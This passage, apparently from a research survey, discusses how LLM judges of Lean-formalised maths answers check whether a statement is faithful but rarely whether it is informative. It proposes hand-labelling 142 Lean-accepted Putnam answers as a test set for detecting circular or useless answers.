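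Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a formal statement is faithful, not whether an answer is informative. Some judges do check for emptiness. *Lean-GAP* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to give a score of 0 if the conclusion is just `True`. But `sInf Property` answers a faithful statement, so a judge that checks only faithfulness has no reason to object to it. The closest evidence on informativeness comes from Gloeckle and colleagues' judge of programming style, which only had to apply a fairly specific rule.

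As of November 2026, little or no published work seems to measure how often language models notice that a correct answer is circular or useless. The 142 Putnam answers from GPT-5.4 that Lean accepted in Sun and colleagues' experiment would make a good test set, but someone would first have to label them by hand.
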